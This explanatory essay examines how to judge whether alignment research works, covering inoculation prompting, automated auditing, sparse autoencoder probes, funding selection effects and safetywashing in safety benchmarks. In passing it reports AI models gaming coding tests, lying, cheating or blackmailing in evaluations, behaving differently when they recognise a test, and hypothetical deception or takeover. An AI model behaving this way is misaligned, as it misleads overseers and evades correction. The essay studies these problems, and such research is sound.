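# How to judge whether alignment research is working, and why research acceleration is hard to measure

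## What counts as progress in alignment research, and why is it hard to see?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It differs from capabilities research, which aims to make systems able to do more, whether or not they become safer. AI companies, universities and non-profits do alignment research, and much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist today.

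One failure alignment research tries to prevent appears when developers train a language model to write code. They often grade the model's programs with automatic tests. A program can pass by solving the problem or by merely containing the answers the tests look for, and training that rewards passing will strengthen either habit. The essay *Alignment is not solved*, by an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, names the company's own Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a model with a strong tendency to take this shortcut. A customer who receives such a program has software that works on the test cases but may not work on anything else. That is a nuisance, but the same gap between what training rewards and what people want could be dangerous in a system that works unsupervised and conceals its shortcuts. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, describes the worst version,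 in which AI systems deceive people and eventually overpower them.

An intervention is anything people do to advance this research, such as pursuing a new training technique, running a programme that trains researchers, or building a tool for researchers to use. The effort has to produce some output, such as a paper, that contains a true finding. Developers then have to use the finding, and their use of it has to lower the risk from AI systems.

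### From effort to lower risk

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the coding failure by changing the training prompts. They took training data full of programs that cheat on their tests, added an instruction to cheat to every prompt, and dropped the instruction after training. Their reasoning was that a model that already cheats on request has nothing to learn from examples of doing so, so training puts little pressure on it to cheat in general. In four settings, each with data that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit, the models picked up less of the habit and kept most of the skill.

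So the effort produced an output and, at least in those four settings, a true finding. Developers have used the idea too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that Anthropic used inoculation prompting when training its production models. The paper then tests whether the technique leaves any misbehaviour behind. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting removed this wider misbehaviour on the standard test questions, but it came back when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even a prompt with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples with written-out reasoning, conditions closer to Anthropic's. These were small, artificial experiments,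 and the team thinks the technique may still be worth using. The experiments leave open the last link in the chain, whether the technique made the production models safer.

*Inoculation Prompting* is also an example of what a programme does, since seven of the eleven people who wrote it came from two training schemes, the Anthropic Fellows Program and ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS). The effort in such a scheme is money and mentors' time, and the output is trained researchers and their papers. After that, the programme depends on the same links as the paper: the finding has to be true, developers have to adopt it, and the models have to become less risky as a result.

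The automated auditing described in *Alignment is not solved* is an example of a tool. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. A second model judges the transcript. The effort goes into building the auditor, the output is a set of scored transcripts, and the finding is that a given model misbehaves in a given way. According to the essay, the audits have helped guide Anthropic's fixes, including a set that targeted misconduct by models acting on their own. The essay reports that the rate of such misconduct has been essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The tool therefore gets through four links, more than most alignment work does. The evidence for the fifth is again a set of test results, and the essay calls its own best metric very imperfect.

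Alignment research lowers risk only if every step between effort and outcome succeeds. A project may produce nothing, or produce a paper whose effect does not hold outside the original set-up. A correct result may never reach the people who train large models. Developers may adopt a fix that removes only the failures their tests catch. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the rest, one project in sixteen would lower risk. Those odds are invented, but they show why a count of papers, which covers only the first step, is weak evidence that the research is working.

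Most of the usual measures still track only research output, such as the papers, citations and graduates that funders can count. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay by a researcher who works on auditing, complains that a project by default gets "one bit of supervision", namely whether people like the published paper. Independent checks on whether findings are true are scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and had a single coder, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 28%, would make such checks uncommon. Benchmark scores are somewhat better evidence of a true finding than paper counts are, but they have their own problems.

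### Ineffective, harmful, not yet productive

Alignment research is ineffective if it leaves alignment no further advanced than it would otherwise have been, and harmful if it leaves alignment worse off. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers) as a possible example of harm. The method makes models behave better, but it may also create an illusion of alignment and so make a deceptive model harder to spot. If that is right, the method could pass the first four links and do harm at the fifth. *Inoculation Prompting* reports a smaller example, in which its technique sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

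Work that is not yet productive is still on its way to a result, and no step in it has failed. It is hard to recognise because from the outside it looks the same as ineffective work. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on supervising AI systems in "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody can easily say what a good answer is, and made little progress. The team has a guess about the cause but no firm explanation. That work may have been a dead end or the slow start of something useful, and the lack of results is consistent with both.

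### Why nobody can observe the last link

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts alignment research with car crash tests, which show roughly what will happen on the road. The AI systems of most concern don't exist yet, so researchers study weaker ones, much as medical researchers might if they had only mice. When that essay was written, models barely deceived anyone, but Anthropic's *Alignment is not solved* lists several later models that lied, cheated or resorted to blackmail in tests. Researchers can now study real misbehaviour, but they still have no system that outthinks the people checking it. The Anthropic essay says alignment is "on easy mode" while people can read and understand what a model does.

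Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. If a change in training reduces the number of lies researchers catch, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at hiding its lies.

Even if powerful systems arrive and all goes well, we won't be able to tell from the outcome which work was responsible, or whether there was ever a danger to avert. Navaie calls alignment an evidence-of-absence problem because a safety claim is a claim that something will not happen, and nobody can ethically test a system until it fails when the failure might destroy civilisation. Aviation regulators face a milder version of this problem. They ask for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour, but they have long records of flights and accidents to reason from. Alignment has no such record, so Navaie offers the aviation figure as an analogy and sets no numerical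 target. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a research programme, run largely by AI agents, whose final product is a probability that the next system is not scheming, that is, not secretly working against its developers. People can't check this probability against a long record either, as they can check a weather forecaster's against hundreds of days, because it concerns a single new and dangerous system.

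A serious failure could also leave no chance to try again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more fully that developers must align a system before it is able to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold afterwards, in conditions they could never safely test. Making a colleague mock dictator of a town reveals little about how he would behave with a real army, since he knows the townspeople can still throw him out. Faking an opportunity to seize power does not solve this, because a system that falls for fake opportunities differs from one that can recognise real ones.

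*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It predicts that capabilities will grow in fairly small steps, so developers can adjust their methods with each model. People would need a model about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can still read and which they can trust to carry on from there, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. The two camps disagree about how far evidence from one generation of models applies to the next. Both accept that the decisive test has not taken place, and the Anthropic essay concedes that many present methods will no longer work in the same way once people cannot understand what the models are doing.

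Informed people can differ widely on how dangerous AI is because the outcome can't yet be observed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. It also notes that many people working with AI in the 2010s thought alignment might have to succeed on the first try. Evidence about present models can reasonably change such estimates, but no event has yet tested either of Dalrymple's estimates.

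### Fast feedback, slow feedback

People usually get better at hard things through a feedback loop, in which they act, see how well it worked, and adjust. A reader's comment on the essay *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* separates three properties of such loops. Speed is how soon the result comes back. Noise is how much of the result is due to chance or other irrelevant causes. Richness is how much information the result carries.

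Programming gives fast, reliable and informative feedback. The programmer often sees within seconds of running the code whether it works, the same code usually gives the same result, and an error message may point to the faulty line. Forecasting is slower, since a question about next year's election takes a year to resolve. The answer also provides only a few bits of information, though it contains little noise if the question is well worded. Forecasters can learn more from it by writing down their reasoning and reviewing it when the result is in.

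Alignment research has two feedback loops that are easy to confuse. The inner loop is about present models, for example whether a training change reduces cheating on tests. An experiment can answer that fairly soon and in some detail, though researchers at Anthropic still describe a slow cycle of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the fix carries over to new situations without damaging the model's abilities. The outer loop is about whether any of this makes future systems safer. An answer takes years, if it comes at all, and may be only a yes or no that many other causes have influenced. In the meantime, researchers can see how their papers are received, but that depends heavily on what a few influential people think is important.

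Another commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* thinks researchers would do active harm by staying where feedback is good, because a feedback loop needs a known target and early-stage science is largely about finding out what the target is. The essay treats the value of quick feedback from current systems as one of the field's open disagreements. It proposes inventing better feedback loops for vague problems, but its author had tested that idea for only a couple of weeks when the essay appeared.

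### Impact and acceleration

Suppose that an intervention passes every link. It may still have made little difference, because someone else might have done the same thing. Another team studied inoculation prompting at the same time as Wichers and colleagues, and it was that team which proposed the name. Without the Wichers paper, developers would probably have had much the same idea to work with. The counterfactual impact of an intervention is a difference:

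counterfactual impact = outcome with the intervention − outcome without it

Acceleration compares speeds instead, and is a ratio:

acceleration = rate of progress with the intervention ÷ rate of progress without it

If a team finishes twelve experiments a month with an AI assistant and would have finished eight without it, the assistant speeds up the team's experiments by a factor of 1.5. If the team would have finished twelve anyway, the factor is 1. Researchers can count the experiments the team finished, but they have to estimate how many it would have finished without the assistant.

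One substitute is the historical rate of progress. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined one scenario of rapid acceleration as a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 rate every four months, a threefold speed-up. The historical rate was actually observed, but in years when budgets and computers were different. METR's measure also combines better algorithms with higher spending on computing power, so a threefold speed-up alone would not show that AI assistance had caused it.

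AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one AI milestone to the next by improving software, and then how much AI help would shorten that time. The human-only baseline is a judgement about work that nobody has done.

An experiment can provide a comparison by having people do some tasks without AI. METR (2026) had difficulty doing this in February because a growing number of software developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI tools. METR thinks their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings that people's sense of their own speed-up did not match the measured one.

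Alignment research also lacks a measure of progress. In capabilities research, METR can express progress as effective compute, which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using the older model's algorithms. This unit is rough but can be used in calculations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. For alignment as a whole, the nearest thing to a progress figure is a guess, such as the estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* that perhaps 10–20% of the work is done.

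## When do poor results show that an approach does not work?

A lack of results, such as Anthropic's on hard fuzzy tasks, should lower confidence in an approach more if results were likely to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the drop.

Suppose a funder thinks a new approach has a 30% chance of working. If it works, there is a 40% chance of a visible result within two years. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%, because a team can get an encouraging result by luck. Two years pass and nothing appears. That had a 60% chance of happening with a working approach and a 90% chance with a useless one, so the probability that the approach works is now

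P(works | no result) = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.22

The funder's estimate falls only from 30% to about 22%, because two years without results was the more likely outcome whether or not the approach works. If successive two-year periods were independent, it would take six without results, or twelve years in total, to bring the estimate below 5%.

Now suppose that a working approach would have had a 90% chance of showing a result in two years:

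P(works | no result) = (0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.045

After the same two years without results, the estimate is now about 4.5%. Poor results are strong evidence against an approach only if a working approach would probably have produced good ones. Statisticians call this probability the power of a test, and it also matters in trials of training programmes.

A good test is also one that a useless approach would probably fail. With the original figures, a visible result would have raised the funder's estimate to 63%. If useless approaches also produced visible results 40% of the time, the same result would have left the estimate at 30%.

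### Idea, execution, test and time

An approach can fail because the idea is wrong, but also because the team carried it out badly, the test measured the wrong thing, or time ran out. Suppose the idea is sound, and there is an 80% chance that the team executes it well, an 80% chance that the test registers a well-executed success, and a 62.5% chance that two years is long enough. The chance of a visible result is then only 40%. To raise it to 90%, each of the three probabilities would have to be about 97%.

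An approach can produce poor results because it was badly executed, badly tested or given too little time, and researchers can check for each of these. If they suspect poor execution, they can build a better version and see whether the result improves. They can check a test by running it on a method known to work and on one that cannot work. It is harder to tell whether an approach needs more time, but they can at least look at whether intermediate results are improving. The more of these explanations they rule out, the stronger the evidence that the approach itself does not work.

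All three can also serve as excuses. A team that expected a 90% chance of success and decides after failing that the test was unfair has in effect lowered that figure to 40%, which leaves its estimate that the approach works at 22% instead of 4.5%. The team may be right about the test, but if it wrote nothing down beforehand, nobody can tell whether it is making an honest correction or an excuse.

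Before seeing the result, the team should write down a prediction with specific numbers: what it expects to see if the idea is right, how confident it is, and what it would count as failure. A stopping condition adds a date and a commitment to drop the work if a specified result hasn't appeared by then.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives a strict rule for when to drop a project. The team, which tries to explain what models do from their internal workings, gives an exploratory project about two weeks to show promise. At the end, the researchers look for an objective task on which their insight makes a difference, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should move on or allow themselves a single extension with its own deadline.

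A two-week deadline suits cheap experiments on existing models. If an idea has only a 5% chance of showing anything in two weeks, a team that followed the rule would drop nearly every good idea of that kind along with the bad ones. The essay says the period should be longer where feedback is slower, as in designing new model architectures, and that a team may treat the deadline as a check-in and consciously choose to continue. That is sensible, but it weakens the protection against drifting.

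### The case of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team developed these rules after a disappointment in its own research. In an earlier progress update, the team said its two main goals were to do basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. By 2025 it had decided to make this work a lower priority.

When a language model reads text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that the model stores more concepts than the list has places, with each concept spread over many places as a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this packing. It turns the list x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z as closely as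 it can. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises non-zero entries in z, and λ sets the balance between them. The entries of z are called latents, and researchers hope that each will stand for one concept that a person can name. Some do. Early SAEs had latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers, and Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which it turned up to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers.

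If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also captured concepts such as deception, they could help people see whether a model was only pretending to be aligned. But nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to compare an SAE's latents with. Researchers instead mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of non-zero latents.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, who reported the negative results in 2025, wanted a test that made no reference to interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious problems later, they should already make possible something that was hard without them. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, which is measurable and of practical interest, and they thought SAEs might outperform other methods at it.

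The team compared SAE probes with linear probes, which are among the simplest tools available. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training on labelled examples sets the weights so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The SAE probes did the same with one or a few latents. The team expected linear probes to be competitive on familiar kinds of prompt, but expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few clean concepts is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

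The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts. Some were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Others put harmful-looking text inside a harmless request, such as asking how many words the text had. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probes scored 1.0 on both the training data and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with a single latent could not even fit the training data. Probes with about twenty latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

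The team then checked whether poor training could explain the result. The original SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations with a chatbot, so they might have missed concepts specific to chat. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on conversations and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probes, and the variations the team tried made little difference. This makes poor training a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out.

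Another experiment suggested that the SAEs were losing information. A linear probe trained on the activations they rebuilt performed about as well on familiar prompts as one trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, its performance was lower by about 0.05 with the original SAEs and 0.04 with the fine-tuned ones.

Several explanations for the poor result remained. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. Or they may have captured misleading patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so that using only a few latents gave no protection. The team guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. In hindsight, it was also no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Written predictions are meant to expose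 this kind of reinterpretation, and the team was open about it, but its doubt makes this single result weaker evidence than it first looked.

SAEs did help in one respect, by revealing flaws in the data. While comparing the two source datasets, the researchers noticed that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental differences from the data, which probably helped the linear probes as well and so made the comparison slightly less favorable to SAEs.

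### From one failure to a decision

The DeepMind researchers called their result disheartening but not enough on its own to change course. They also had results from other teams. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on 113 classification tasks. The SAE probes had no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Other groups found negative results on steering (pushing a model's answers towards a chosen concept) and on making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

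Several failures are stronger evidence than one. Suppose, using the invented figures again, that a working approach has a 40% chance of passing each of four tests and a useless one has a 10% chance. A working approach would then fail all four 13% of the time and a useless one 66% of the time, so an initial estimate of 30% would drop to about 8%. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but the four here were not entirely independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the 113-task study and the DeepMind one.

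*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers had built a strong enough alternative to compare them with. The researchers found this discouraging because they wanted SAEs to win. A useless method can easily seem to work when it is compared with a weak alternative.

How much poor results show also depends on the claim being tested. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and that the field had probably invested too much in them in the hope that they would. A method with that much potential should have beaten simple alternatives on something important without a long search. The same failures are little evidence against the claim that SAEs are sometimes useful, because that claim predicts much less. The team kept SAEs as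 a tool and said they might return to the research if someone made real progress on the core problems or found an important and tractable question.

Google DeepMind's December essay is more critical of the team's past choices. It says that the researchers spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made significant tactical errors by judging progress on how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. Reconstruction improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. The tests on outside tasks had been far more informative.

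With its "pragmatic" programme, the team tries to build such tests in from the start. Researchers name a goal that matters for the safety of future systems, then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track the goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. The essay's main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it recognised a test. The best method was to subtract a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the effort put into them.

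Critics think pragmatic interpretability gives up too much. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that fully understanding models could produce guarantees, such as that a system is honestly reporting its beliefs, and doubts that pragmatic work could change the situation as much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging the tools by a chosen downstream metric. DeepMind's essay concedes part of this, noting that a lie detector that only catches a model writing that it should lie could do very well on a proxy task but miss real deception. The essay recommends continuing to check whether the task still tracks the goal, which leaves a good deal to the researchers' judgement.

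### The defence, and the dispute in 2026

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results come from testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the wrong kind of task. Detecting harmful intent and steering a model towards a topic both start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. A linear probe can learn such a concept from labelled examples of the model's original activations, while an SAE probe works from a reconstruction that can only contain less information. On this view, SAEs should do better when researchers don't know which concept they are looking for.

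In one of the paper's examples, researchers studying news headlines used an SAE to list concepts, then picked out those that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from prompting a language model or from older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggested planning, and further experiments confirmed it.

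An unreliable latent is also less of a problem in this kind of work, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check whether the pattern holds.

The distinction fits what DeepMind found, since the question marks were a surprise of this kind. But Peng and colleagues drew it after the failures were known, so it needs its own tests, comparing SAEs with strong alternatives at discovery. The evidence so far is mixed. SAEs did better in such a comparison in the headline study, though Movva led that study as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could uncover misleading patterns in datasets about as well as SAEs.

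Research in 2026 has raised doubts about the tests on which SAEs used to succeed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so that the latents could be checked against the true features, which are normally unknown. In the more realistic of the paper's two settings, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. SAEs could therefore do well on reconstruction, the measure DeepMind had relied on in 2024, while missing most of the features.

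The same team then deliberately weakened some SAEs, by freezing part of the network at random values or keeping it close to them, and compared them with normal SAEs on a real language model. The weakened SAEs scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their latents, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. The rest of each weakened network still trained normally, so these SAEs were not purely random. But if a method scores nearly as well with much of its learning disabled, a high score is not strong evidence that the learning worked.

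In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, scores on these two tests fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. The most reliable test in the audit was based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The faults in the test suite are therefore only a weak reason to dismiss the negative results on SAEs, since one of the main ones came from the method the audit found most reliable.

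Many researchers have kept working on SAEs. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026) tries to diagnose and repair unreliability in one common type. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) deals with SAEs that perform well on the usual measures but don't learn reproducible features. The case that SAEs will transform interpretability currently looks weak. It is still unclear how useful they are as a discovery tool and how many of their faults can be fixed. Smith and colleagues warned in 2025 that fixable faults are extremely hard to tell apart from fundamental ones.

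### When steady results mislead

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a steady flow of results that an approach is working. John Wentworth, a critic of mainstream alignment research, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field has made this mistake. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

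Wentworth's argument is about who stays in the field. In his example, Alice and Bob are both new to it. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when, for example, someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves into policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He soon has small but tangible outputs, so he continues and his funders keep paying. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds, but Bob's outputs are easy to measure, unlike his effect on humanity's survival.

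If funders renew only projects with visible output, they can quickly shift research away from the problems that matter most, even when no researcher is lazy or dishonest. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 20 address the hard problems that matter most and 80 address easier ones. Each hard project has a 10% chance of visible output in a year, and each easy one has an 80% chance. After one round of renewals, about 2 hard projects and 64 easy ones remain, so the hard problems' share falls from 20% to 3%.

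Wentworth adds that an AI company choosing between safety theories will tend to favour one that lets it keep building. He also thinks some researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to approach it, and switch to something easier without quite admitting it. He puts much of the blame on recruitment through university effective altruism groups and would rather attract people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

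The selection argument is persuasive about output. If easy work produces papers at the same rate whether or not it helps alignment, a run of papers should not change anyone's estimate that it helps. The argument doesn't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth says they could be the right ones, but he assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His account of researchers flinching is weaker, because he expects anyone who flinches to rationalise the choice, so a researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem would look the same as one who flinched.

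Google DeepMind's researchers defend work on tractable problems by arguing that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that people advance faster per unit of effort when they get feedback. They also think many researchers are drawn to deep, open-ended questions over tractable ones because they enjoy them, so the field may have more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies. A researcher who tries one approach to a hard problem for two weeks, then another, is still persisting with the problem, although Alice might reply that some problems yield no results at all for years.

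Commenters on the DeepMind essay debated a similar charge. One complained that large parts of AI safety no longer even try to solve misalignment, and argued that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries around a theory of impact. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that techniques such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. The same side argued that if the outcome could go either way, many different improvements should be able to change it. The critic answered that such work reduces risk only with some luck and can easily do harm, so he preferred research that would let people know in advance that it had succeeded.

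Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs one deep insight, Bob's papers are almost no evidence of progress, but if many partial safeguards add up, the papers may be some evidence. Either way, a funder should ask what Bob's results would look like if his approach were useless for powerful systems. If they would look much the same, more of them won't help show whether the approach works.

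### Deciding when to stop

An approach that probably won't work may still be worth pursuing, and one that probably will may not be. The decision depends on what continuing would bring compared with what the same people could do elsewhere:

value of continuing = P(works) × P(success in the next period | works) × value of success − cost

The approach now has a 22% chance of being workable and, if it is, a 40% chance of succeeding in the next two years. If success is worth 100 units and we subtract 3 for the effort of two more years, continuing is worth about 0.22 × 0.4 × 100 − 3, or roughly 6 units. The team should stay if its best alternative has a net value of 4 units and leave if the alternative has a net value of 8, even though its opinion of the approach is the same in both cases. The two years already spent matter only for what they taught the team. The value of continuing should also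 include anything useful the team would learn from another failure, and the option of stopping later.

The Google DeepMind team gave SAEs lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the level of investment, and because it had other things to work on, including models that reason at length before answering. It thought it could make a large difference much more easily there than in SAE research, where many people had already solved the easier problems.

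The calculation is different for a whole field, because the first few people on an approach usually add more than the fiftieth. Suppose there are twenty researchers and two approaches, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 10%, and each needs ten people. If all twenty join the better approach and the extra ten add nothing, the chance of success is 30%. If they split evenly and the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one approach works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. The field should therefore keep ten people on the weaker approach, even though every researcher agrees that it is weaker, unless moving them would raise the better approach's chance above 37%.

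A researcher deciding whether to drop a problem has to consider her own skills and career, while the field can average over many researchers. If Alice, a newcomer, gets nowhere on eliciting latent knowledge after a few months, she is right to give up if she sees no way to approach it and could do good policy work instead. But if a typical newcomer has only a 2% chance of getting anywhere in that time, her failure is strong evidence about her own prospects and almost no evidence about whether the problem can be solved. Her leaving hurts the field only if nobody better suited takes up the problem.

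An approach that should have kept ten people can easily lose all of them when everyone responds to the same discouraging evidence, even though each researcher may have a good reason to leave. Funders can prevent this better than researchers can, because they can see how many people remain and pay a few of the best suited to stay. Those few also need a stopping condition, but it should allow more time than DeepMind's two weeks, based on how long a working version of the approach would probably take to show some results.

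## Can a benchmark score show progress on alignment?

Funders could decide more easily which projects to renew if alignment had a score that rose when research succeeded. Much of AI research already has such scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests with scoring rules for comparing models or methods. Many benchmarks are presented as measuring honesty, ethics or safety, but a higher score is evidence of progress on alignment only if nothing else is likely to have raised it.

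### Safety scores and general ability

The most obvious alternative cause is that the model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating.

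Next they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores on which the models differed most:

capabilities scoreᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's rescaled score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores, because a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others. The large model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

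Finally, the team scored the same models on safety benchmarks, with every scale turned so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings. Spearman's correlation does this from the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

If five models rank the same on both scales except that the third and fourth swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with that correlation is about as distinct from general ability as another ability test would be. The paper calls anything below 40% low.

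| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an AI judge prefers | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
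| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Suppose a company trains a much larger model and its TruthfulQA score rises by ten points. A new honesty technique may have contributed, but the larger model would probably have scored higher without it. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing". They give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported scores on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. The benchmark's makers had included that part as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

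Sometimes changing the formula removes the problem. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% sure, and another answers 90% correctly and always says it is 90% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. In its simplest form, the score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second appears much better calibrated. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

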